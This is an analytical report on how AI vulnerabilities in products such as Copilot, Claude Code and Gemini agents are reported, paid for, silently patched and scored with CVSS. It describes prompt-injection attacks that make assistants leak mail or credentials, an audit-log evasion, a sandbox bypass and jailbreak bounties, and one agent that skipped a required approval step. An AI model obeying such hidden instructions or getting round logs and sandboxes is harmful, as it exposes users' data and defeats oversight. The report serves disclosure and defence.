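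The comparison suggests that vulnerability channels collect little information about the kinds of harm that reach the news most often. It can't establish which problems are most dangerous, because journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's false claim about an election than a quiet theft of data, and security conferences select technical papers.

### What the bounties pay for

In the study, 33 vendors published reward information covering AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same for these as for other flaws of equal severity. Nine paid more than for most traditional flaws and four paid less, but no vendor's top AI reward exceeded its top reward for ordinary software.

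Bounty payments can still steer researchers towards code flaws. In Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, a high-quality report of an "important" code injection flaw earns $20,000. A report of the same quality and severity earns $4,000 if it concerns inference manipulation, a category specific to AI. Several kinds of finding typically earn nothing, including prompt injections that affect only the attacker and attempts to extract the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model. Microsoft may also decline to pay for types of flaw it is already working to mitigate broadly. It tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI.

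OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026, alongside its existing security bounty. According to OpenAI (2026), the programme covers text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time, which means reviewers can reproduce it. The invoice trick, which succeeded in 30 of 200 tests, would not qualify, but an attacker who sent it to 10,000 inboxes could expect about 1,500 successes. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Even a paid report may never receive a CVE identifier, since OpenAI's CVE policy excludes model behaviour.

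Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025, after managers admitted that the scope of its AI rewards "wasn't always clear", as TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the rules exclude prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. They do cover attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data, and prompt injection is an obvious way to carry out such attacks. To get paid, a researcher would presumably have to demonstrate the damage, not just show that a model follows hidden text.

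Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic's public bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations, which the company asks people to email to a separate address. Anthropic has offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, but only in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) likewise asked approved applicants for a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Someone outside these programmes could find the same jailbreak and have no way to be paid for reporting it.

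GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses a different standard. Its *Raising the bar* treats prompt injection as a "shared responsibility" when the user chose to give the malicious content to an AI tool. Showing only that untrusted text can influence the output of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, earns nothing. Sharing responsibility is reasonable when someone downloads a stranger's code and asks an assistant to run it. It is harder to apply to the email assistant, whose users did not choose to receive the invoice. OpenAI would consider an attack of that kind if it worked often enough, so the student's decision to report could depend largely on whose product she tested.

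### More reports and fewer places to send them

AI tools have made it much easier to write vulnerability reports, including bad ones. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty because a surge of invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google had warned in March about hallucinated bugs and findings with little impact (Keverenge 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). These reports mostly concerned ordinary software, not AI models.

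GitHub has kept its bounty open but now requires a working demonstration of harm. It gives branded merchandise instead of money for findings that lead to a fix but show little security impact. Anthropic may close unproven AI-written reports without paying.

Stricter bounty rules reduce the number of weak reports, but they may also discourage a student who has found a real flaw and can't yet prove what an attacker would gain from it. Anyone judging a count based on bounty reports should check how the programme's rules have changed. Microsoft, for example, raised its Copilot rewards in November 2024 and began paying for moderate-severity flaws in February 2025. Either change could bring in more reports even if the product stayed the same.

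### Legal protection and permission to publish

A safe harbour clause is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. That works out at about 54 vendors, or a fifth of the full sample.

Anthropic says it will not pursue legal action over good-faith research that complies with its bounty policy, but this promise may not cover everything a researcher does. Anthropic alone judges whether the research qualifies. The policy covers infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, so it isn't clear whether someone who tests jailbreaks and emails the results to the separate address has the same protection. The clause also does not guarantee that a researcher who breaks the normal terms of use will keep their account.

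HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, has separate fields for general safe harbour and AI safe harbour. Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme in favour of the bounty. In the record for the closed programme, the general field was marked "true" and the AI field was empty. The empty field doesn't mean AI safe harbour was refused, but a researcher can't assume that general protection for security testing extends to experiments on a model's behaviour.

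Reporting can also delay publication. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until it gives written permission. The policy sets no deadline for that permission, although HackerOne's disclosure guidelines also apply. A student with a conference deadline might prefer not to report under these terms.

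Some people evidently post weaknesses publicly without first reporting them to the vendor. A May 2025 update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums. Such reports help the company catch up with what finders have posted, but a weakness can be widely known before it enters the vendor's reporting system, if it ever does.

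### Why vendors keep model behaviour separate

Piao and colleagues collected vendors' reasons for excluding AI problems. Eight vendors said the problems had no demonstrable security impact, and seven regarded them as expected behaviour. Five cited findings that reviewers could not reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem directly.

Reproducing a reported vulnerability is difficult because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, but vendors can handle this with a success threshold, as OpenAI has done. Google also told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This argument about impact is weaker, because a jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a biological weapon puts other people at risk, even if one that produces a rude poem does not. Anthropic and OpenAI have run private bounties for jailbreaks,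 so they evidently think some are serious enough to pay for.

Google also has a practical reason for using another channel. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that feedback sent from inside a product records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. The company's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* argue that abuse risks are often part of a useful feature, so the remedy is to stop people exploiting the feature at scale, and disabling it is often the wrong response.

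These are good reasons to give the reports to different staff, but they don't explain why the public should learn less about them. Microsoft takes these reports through a separate "AI derived harm" option on its reporting form, Google through feedback buttons and Anthropic by email, but no public vulnerability count includes them. These channels also generally offer less money and recognition than a bounty, so finders have less reason to use them.

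Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors track reports of content problems and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, though they don't ask vendors to include these problems in their bounties. Until more vendors share this data, someone comparing two companies should ask each how many reports its safety channel received, because a company with no recorded jailbreaks may have thousands in a feedback system.

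### What open-source developers discuss

People raise many security problems in public without going through a formal channel. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, looked for these problems in discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They began with models that had at least one like and one download, then followed links from the models' pages to related GitHub projects. After removing posts by bots, they had about 2.2 million discussions.

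Searching for words such as "vulnerability" and "CVE" found only about 1% of the discussions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore labelled 723 posts by hand and used them to train a small language model to recognise security discussions that lacked those words. The discussions it found, together with 445 posts they had confirmed themselves, made a collection of 312,868. Only 320 of these, or 0.102%, were linked to a CVE identifier, although Nguyen and colleagues report the share as fewer than 0.1%.

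The 99.9% figure counts discussions, and several discussions can concern one flaw, so it doesn't show that 99.9% of AI vulnerabilities never reach the CVE list. When attackers put hidden cryptocurrency miners into a package from Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, developers raised the problem in the main project and separately in several projects that used the package. The GitHub data also include proposed code changes, so a bug report and its fix can count as two discussions.

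The classifier's mistakes matter less. Nguyen and colleagues checked a sample of the posts and found that 13.3% were false positives. Removing the same proportion from the whole collection would leave about 271,000 posts and raise the CVE share only to 0.12%.

Their broad definition of a security issue matters more. They analysed 753 genuine posts in detail, and the most common group of problems, found in 35% of posts, was incompatibility between files, frameworks or other components. One example was a crash caused by an unrecognised file type. Such a crash can make a system unavailable, but a CNA would often treat it as an ordinary bug.

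The search method may also have lowered the share of posts that cite a CVE. About 23,500 GitHub posts contained a security keyword but were not in the hand-labelled set, and the classifier seems to have searched mainly for posts without keywords. If the collection left out all 23,500, it left out many of the posts most likely to cite a CVE. Even if all of them cited one, adding them back would raise the share to about 7%.

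Even a perfect count of links would not measure how many flaws receive identifiers. A developer may discuss a flaw without mentioning its CVE, or before it has one. Another may cite an old CVE when asking a project to update a component, which adds a link but no newly recorded flaw.

A rough calculation shows how much these choices matter. If a third of the 271,000 posts describe something a CNA would accept, and there are ten such posts for each distinct flaw, there are about 9,000 flaws. If the 320 linked posts each concern a different flaw, about 3.5% of the flaws have identifiers, roughly 30 times the published ratio. These assumptions are invented, and others would give a very different answer.

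The study is better evidence that potentially serious problems appear first, and perhaps sometimes only, in ordinary forum threads. In one discussion of a Llama model, developers reported getting responses that contained what looked like other users' data. Problems with models and data made up only about 16% of the issues that Nguyen and colleagues coded in the 753 posts, and most of the rest involved software and outside components. All of this evidence comes from open-source projects, where anyone can read the complaints. Discussions of closed models may be inside the vendor's support system, where outsiders can't count them.

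## Fixes that vendors make without public notice

A vendor can accept a report and repair the flaw without publishing a record, which leaves nothing to count. If two vendors each repair 50 similar flaws and only one publishes records, that vendor looks less secure because its count is 50 and the other's is zero.

### Why hosted products are easy to repair quietly

When customers install software themselves, the vendor has to tell them about a new version, and anyone can compare the old files with the new ones. A hosted AI product runs on the vendor's computers. To stop the invoice trick, the maker of the invented email assistant could add a filter that strips invisible text from incoming mail, put a warning in the system prompt, or retrain the model. Each change would reach all million users at once, without any of them having to install anything.

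According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers of hosted language models change the weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the endpoint, the address that customers' software calls. Customers may not notice these changes, because the product keeps its name.

Some repairs may be too frequent to announce one by one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, describes a hypothetical company that trains its model every 24 hours to resist newly found jailbreaks. If each round of training received a CVE identifier, a single product could add 365 records a year, and its count would mostly reflect how often the company updated the model.

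### The gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. Each time it opens a file, it should record this in the company's audit log, so that an investigator can later find out who read what. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing it. He then found that a user could cause this deliberately with a simple change to the request. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files this way without any entry in the log.

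In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman says he reported the problem immediately. On 10 July he saw that Copilot's behaviour had changed, while Microsoft's tracking page still gave the status as "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

When Korman asked about a CVE identifier, Microsoft replied that it assigns them when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach Copilot automatically. He pointed out that this differed from the company's published policy. Microsoft then explained that it had rated the flaw "important", below its threshold of "critical". On 14 August it told him that it did not plan to notify customers.

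Microsoft's side of the dispute comes only from the replies Korman quotes. *AI assistant*, a report by the German technology news site heise, covers the dispute but adds no statement from the company. Both accounts mention that Michael Bargury, who runs another security company, had shown the logging problem at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. Some companies may therefore have had incomplete logs for a year, and anyone who attended the talk could have known how to exploit the problem.

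### Which cloud flaws get identifiers

Microsoft's first answer to Korman resembles an old CVE rule. From 2019, a CNA could assign an identifier to a cloud flaw if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve", according to Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022). Researchers disliked the results. TechTarget's *Tenable slams Microsoft over Azure vulnerabilities* describes a complaint from the security firm Tenable, which had reported two flaws it considered critical in a cloud data service, both of which Microsoft patched silently.

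In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would begin issuing identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't have to do anything. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes the announcement. Microsoft was still issuing them in May 2026, when Security Point Break (2026) reported several such advisories, including one for a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 in Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. Google has also issued identifiers for cloud flaws. The University of Hong Kong's alert *Critical 10/10 Microsoft Cloud Security Vulnerability Confirmed* mentions both companies in connection with flaws that received the maximum score.

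Microsoft applied the new policy to a Copilot flaw called SearchLeak. As Windows Report's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files* explains, the security firm Varonis found that an attacker could hide instructions to Copilot in a link to a genuine Microsoft address. If the victim clicked it, Copilot could search their mailbox and send what it found to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but the flaw still received an identifier, CVE-2026-42824.

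The audit-log gap was also a server-side flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that customers could not patch. It differed from the other Copilot flaw in its severity rating, which Microsoft decides. A count of Copilot's CVEs therefore can't show how many server-side flaws Microsoft fixed after rating them "important" or lower. The policy also affects comparisons over time, because Microsoft would have published more CVE records for its cloud services after June 2024 even if their security had not changed. OpenAI's policy is generally not to assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers, so it might not have assigned one to either Copilot flaw.

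The CVE Program's own test, which is only a recommendation, includes whether other people need to assess their risk. Korman concedes that Microsoft followed its own policy, but argues that a flaw's severity rating shouldn't determine whether customers have a risk to assess. He has a good case, because a hospital that uses audit logs to show that it protects patients' records would want to know that the logs were unreliable, even if it had no patch to install.

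### Three bounties for coding agents

Customers had more to do in a group of cases made public in April 2026. The security engineer Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University attacked three AI agents that work on code stored on GitHub. The agents had access to passwords and other secrets, and they read text that strangers could write, such as the title of a proposed code change. Guan and his colleagues put instructions in that text and got the agents to reveal secrets on GitHub itself. They called the attack Comment and Control.

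All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid for them, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Vendor and product | Bounty | Vendor's assessment | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Critical, with a score of 9.4 | Blocked one tool and added a warning to the documentation |
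| Google, Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Confirmed | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub, Copilot Agent | $500 | A known architectural limitation | None |

Guan submitted the Anthropic finding in October 2025 and received the bounty in November. GitHub first replied that the issue was known and that it could not reproduce it, then paid in March 2026. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) first reported the story on 15 April. At that point, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions. SecurityWeek described the attack in May and mentioned no advisory from any of them.

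Anthropic had warned in its documentation that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and recommended using it only on code changes from trusted people. Someone who read that page carefully could have avoided the problem. But existing users couldn't learn from the warning that researchers had stolen credentials this way, and they had no particular reason to reread the documentation.

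The argument that customers don't need to do anything is hard to apply to the Anthropic and Google tools, because they run in workflows that customers set up. Many developers pin such tools to one version so that an update can't break anything. Guan told Lyons that "some of the users are pinned to a vulnerable version" and may never find out. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own infrastructure, so the argument would fit it better if GitHub had removed the flaw.

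Guan had another dispute with Anthropic in May 2026, this time over Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Its network sandbox should block connections to addresses the user has not approved, but Guan found that an attacker could get past it with a disguised address. The flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Guan complained that Anthropic had fixed it without assigning an identifier or mentioning it in the release notes.

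Anthropic answered that its own staff had found the flaw first. It had published the code change on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Both accounts can be true. Anyone could read the code change, but most users don't, and no count of CVEs included the flaw.

An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did receive an identifier, CVE-2025-66479, but Anthropic's record names the "sandbox-runtime" library, not Claude Code. Guan thinks most Claude Code users have never heard of the library. Other Claude Code flaws have ordinary public records. For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes how malicious code inside the sandbox could set itself up to run outside it later. Someone counting Claude Code's flaws would easily find that entry, could miss the library flaw, and would find no record of the disguised-address flaw.

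### Whether silence is justified

People who defend silent fixes usually argue that users gain nothing from hearing about them. If the maker of the email assistant blocks the invoice trick for everyone on Tuesday, an advisory on Wednesday gives users nothing to install. It may also worry them and distract security staff from urgent patches elsewhere.

Vendors can also argue that details help attackers, and AI has strengthened this argument. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents had only a rough idea of what a flaw concerned but worked out how to exploit it before the patch was public. Even a vague advisory might now give attackers enough information to build an exploit.

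That example is about open-source software, where people can remain vulnerable until they update. Once a vendor has completely repaired a hosted service, attackers can no longer use the details against it. They might still use the details against similar products, and Comment and Control worked on three products. If Anthropic had published everything in November 2025, attackers could have tried the method on GitHub's agent months before GitHub paid its bounty. This risk is a good reason to delay an advisory until the other vendors have had time to respond, but a much weaker reason never to publish one.

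A partial repair makes it harder to decide whether to publish a flaw's details, because they remain useful to attackers as well as customers. Guan advises giving an agent only the tools and secrets it needs for its task, which a customer can do without waiting for a patch. But The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that the automatic scanners many companies rely on will not flag the product without a CVE identifier.

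The audit-log case shows why telling customers about a flaw can matter even after the vendor has fully fixed it. Microsoft's fix made later entries reliable but could not fill in the missing ones. A company that investigated a leak in early 2025 might have cleared an employee because the log showed no access. If Microsoft had notified its customers, that company could have reopened the case and looked for other evidence, such as emails or copies of the files. Without notice, most customers had no reason to look, so nobody knows how often people used the gap.

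Public records also let outsiders check whether a repair worked. *X.js* (2026), a collection of tests for flaws in JavaScript packages, reports 94 cases in which the test attack still succeeded on the version that the advisory listed as patched. Some of these had harmless explanations, such as a wrong version number in the advisory. In two packages the attack also worked on the newest release, and developers were downloading those releases more than 980,000 and 500,000 times a week. Nobody could run this check on a silent fix, because no advisory would list a patched version to test.

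Vendors probably don't need to issue an advisory for each daily jailbreak fix. The case for public notice is much stronger when a flaw may already have exposed data or when some customers are still running the old version. Vendors could also publish yearly totals of accepted reports and silent fixes, which would give analysts better counts without showing attackers how the attacks worked.

### Partial fixes

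Programmers can often remove a software flaw entirely by correcting the faulty code. Retraining a model or adding a warning to its instructions usually makes unwanted behaviour less likely, but differently worded prompts may still trigger it.

The repairs for Comment and Control were of this kind. Google gave the Gemini agent new instructions to be more careful but left it with the same tools, so an attacker who got past the instructions could do as much damage as before. Anthropic blocked the tool that Guan had used. He thought the method would still work in principle with a different payload, though he did not try a full bypass after the fix.

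*SkillSecurer* (2026) tested repairs to five "skills", which are sets of written instructions that teach an agent to do a task, with six runs of each. Prompt injection succeeded in 13 of the 30 runs before the repairs and in three afterwards. In one of the three, the repaired instructions required the agent to show a warning and wait for the user's approval, but the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, went ahead without doing either. In the other two, the new prohibition was in a troubleshooting section that the models never reached.

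Three of the skills had no successful attacks after the repairs, but six runs are too few to show that an attack has stopped working. An attack with a one-in-three chance of success would fail in all six runs about 9% of the time.

Suppose retraining reduces the success rate of the invoice trick from 15% to 3%. An attacker who sends 10,000 invoices can now expect 300 successes instead of 1,500. That is a large improvement, but emails cost almost nothing to send, so the attacker could get back to 1,500 by sending 50,000. The vendor may still mark the report as fixed, and a database that records only "open" or "fixed" would show a fall to 3% the same way as a fall to zero.

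### Detecting unannounced changes

Outsiders can sometimes detect changes to a hosted model by sending it the same input repeatedly. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each position in its answer. Some vendors provide the highest of these probabilities on request.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared successive groups of 24 readings and flagged a change only if the difference was both large and at least 12 standard deviations outside the endpoint's normal variation.

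The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to stay the same because anyone can download their parameters. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

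This method needs access to the probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, supplied them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they developed a test that uses only the model's answers. They looked for inputs where two possible first tokens were almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then always gives the same token.

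Daily tests of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A tester should therefore read the provider's change log before calling a change unannounced.

Neither method can show whether a change was a security fix, because new hardware or a mistake can also alter a model's output. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. These tests could also miss security fixes. If a vendor adds a separate filter that blocks suspicious prompts, the letter "x" would presumably pass through it and produce the same answer as before.

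To find out whether a particular weakness has changed, a tester needs to repeat a security test with the same attacks, the same settings and, if possible, dated versions of the model. If an older version is still available, rerunning it helps show whether the model or the testing setup changed.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose the invoice trick works in 30 of 200 attempts in March (15%) and 18 of 200 in June (9%). A gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time even if the model were unchanged. With 2,000 attempts each month, chance alone would almost never produce the same gap. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns that researchers often report changes in a model's behaviour without this kind of error analysis, and recommends testing the measurement method on models altered by a known amount.

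A well-known study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) notes. The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in the March version to 10% in the June version. *Test Before You Deploy* cites this result but says the drop happened without a version change. The result shows that two versions of a model can behave very differently, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI secretly altered one of them.

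Researchers have repeated jailbreak tests on successive models, with mixed results. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and reported generally lower success rates on newer models. *PandaGuard* (2025), which covers more model families, found no consistent improvement over time, and Qwen3 could be easier to jailbreak than the older Qwen2.5. Where rates fell, it may be because developers had trained newer models to resist methods that were already public. If so, the lower rates would be little evidence that these models resist new attacks.

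A model that refuses nearly everything will score well on harmlessness, so a change in that score between versions may come from a change in how readily the model refuses, even if the vendor fixed no particular weakness. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

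These studies compare named releases, so they can't show how often vendors repair security flaws without telling anyone. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how common such fixes are in AI software. The 37 changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues detected don't provide one, because some or all of them may have been unrelated to security.

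## Scoring the severity of model weaknesses with CVSS

When a vendor does publish a record, it usually includes a severity score, and many totals count only the flaws with the highest scores. CVSS rates scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical, so a difference of a few tenths of a point can determine whether an AI flaw is included in a count of critical vulnerabilities.

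### The version 3.1 equations

Version 3.1 of CVSS was released in 2019 and is still widely used. A scorer rates a flaw on eight base metrics, and the specification from FIRST assigns a weight to most of the possible ratings.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
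| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (0.68 and 0.50 for low and high if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches a component under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed, which selects the formula |
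| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much of each is lost | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The three kinds of loss combine into one number, and the four metrics about the attack into another:

combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If scope is unchanged:

impact = 6.42 × combined loss

score = impact + exploitability

If scope is changed:

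impact = 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)^15

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability)

The calculator caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0, no matter how easy the attack is.

FIRST's working group set the constants in the CVSS formula by sorting real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then working with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it reproduced those bands. The constants have no physical meaning. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, and it says that a combination of metric values it expected to be "high" may score anywhere from 6.6 (medium) to 9.3 (critical).

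Two optional groups of metrics can adjust the base score. Temporal metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether exploit code or a patch exists. Environmental metrics describe one organisation's systems. Publishers usually give only the base score, because it is the same for everyone.

### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the equations used in earlier versions with a lookup table. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 sets and asked experts to compare examples from each, which allowed it to rank the sets by severity. Each set received a score, which the calculator adjusts slightly for different combinations within the set.

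The attack complexity metric now covers only the security measures an attacker has to get around. A new metric, attack requirements, covers other conditions the attack depends on, such as a brief period in which it has to arrive. User interaction is now rated as none, passive or active. Scorers no longer rate scope. Instead, they rate the three kinds of loss twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems affected.

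Under CVSS version 4.0, publishers are supposed to label each score by the metrics used to calculate it, so "CVSS-B" means base metrics only. Without evidence about attackers, the score is calculated as if attacks were already happening. A total that combines scores from version 4.0 and an earlier version mixes two different scales.

### EchoLeak's score

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025. According to a post quoted on *CVE-2025-32711*, a page kept by the security company Intruder, the attacker sends an email that nobody has to open. When the recipient later asks Copilot a routine question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, and instructions hidden in the email can make Copilot disclose data. The invoice trick on the invented email assistant works the same way.

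The public record, republished by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), confirms Microsoft's ratings. Anyone on the internet could carry out the attack, which had low complexity and required no account or help from the victim. The damage extended to another component, with a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability.

The calculation runs as follows:

combined loss = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.657

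impact = 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)^15 = 4.72

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

score = 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

That puts EchoLeak just inside the critical range. The NVD scored it 7.5 because its analysts judged that scope was unchanged and that there was no loss of integrity. The table shows how Microsoft's score changes when a scorer answers one or two questions differently.

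| Change to Microsoft's ratings | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | Critical |
| No loss of integrity | 8.6 | High |
| Scope unchanged | 8.2 | High |
| User interaction required | 8.2 | High |
| Attack complexity high | 7.5 | High |
| Scope unchanged, no loss of integrity (the NVD's version) | 7.5 | High |
| The NVD's version, with user interaction required | 6.5 | Medium |

Any one of these changes takes EchoLeak out of the critical band, and there is some case for each. The victim has to ask Copilot a question before anything happens, which looks like user interaction, but people ask Copilot questions all day, so the attacker can count on it. Version 4.0 would let a scorer call this passive interaction, which seems a better description than either answer in version 3.1.

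Scope is harder to score because it assumes that one can draw a line around the vulnerable component and say which security authority controls it. Copilot reads a mailbox that belongs to the email service, so Microsoft can reasonably say that the damage crossed a boundary. But Copilot and the mailbox are both parts of Microsoft 365, and Copilot was already allowed to read the mail. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application. A mailbox serves several applications, and an AI agent may be connected to dozens of such services, which differ between customers.

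Other Copilot records show the same variety. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a later data leak with the same ratings as EchoLeak and a score of 9.3. Its temporal score is lower, at 8.1, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw and no exploit code was known. EchoLeak has the same temporal ratings, so its temporal score is also 8.1, which CVSS rates as high rather than critical.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025) describes a leak in Copilot's Business Chat with a CVSS score of 7.5 and unchanged scope. That score is "high" in CVSS, but Microsoft separately rates the flaw "critical". Anyone counting critical Copilot flaws therefore has to say which scale they used.

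### Attacks that work some of the time

Under CVSS 3.1, low attack complexity means an attacker "can expect repeatable success". This is easy to judge for most software bugs because the same input produces the same result, but a language model may obey a hidden instruction once and ignore it the next time.

Suppose a malicious email has a 2% chance of working each time an assistant reads it. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

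1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 = 1 − 0.133 = 0.867, or about 87%.

An attack that succeeds in 2% of attempts would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 98% chance in 200. No CVSS base metric records the success rate, the number of attempts or the cost of each one. The scorer has to rate attack complexity as either "low" or "high", and for EchoLeak that choice changes the score by 1.8 points. Failing 98 times in 100 suggests high complexity, but if the attacker can send 100 emails in a second, success is likely enough that "low" is also defensible.

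The 87% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If the email always works on one assistant in 50 because of how its owner set it up, and never works on the other 49, sending it 100 times to the same person still gives only a 2% chance of success. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, so anyone measuring a success rate should repeat the attack on the same target as well as try many targets. A vendor may also notice the repeated emails and block them.

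Version 4.0 helps a little. Its attack complexity metric explicitly does not depend on how many attempts an attack takes, but its attack requirements metric allows for attacks that "may need to be launched multiple times", and gives a race condition as the example. A scorer could put an unreliable prompt injection in that category. However, the metric has only two values, none and present, so an attack that works 2% of the time would get the same rating as one that works 60% of the time.

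In CVSS version 3.1, the temporal metric for exploit code distinguishes code that works in every situation from code that works in most. Its weights run from 0.91 to 1, so it can lower a score by at most 9%. That is too little to reflect the thirtyfold difference in results between an attack that succeeds 2% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time.

### Harm that is not a loss of data or service

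CVSS scores damage only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. That works well for EchoLeak, which mainly revealed private data, but badly for several common worries about AI. Every attack in the table comes over the network, is simple, needs no privileges or user interaction, and leaves scope unchanged.

| Problem | How a scorer might rate the loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbroken chatbot gives instructions for making a poison | None | 0 |
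| A hiring assistant ranks applicants unfairly because of their names | None | 0 |
| An attacker changes a medical assistant's advice | High loss of integrity | 7.5 |
| An attacker makes an agent run up a huge bill while the service stays available | None | 0 |
| The same attack, if it also slows the service | Low loss of availability | 5.3 |
| The same attack, if it stops the service | High loss of availability | 7.5 |

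These problems can still cause harm despite scoring zero. The hiring assistant's bias may not involve an attacker, and few people would call it a vulnerability in the CVE Program's sense. A low average score for a company's AI products is no evidence about whether its hiring software is fair.

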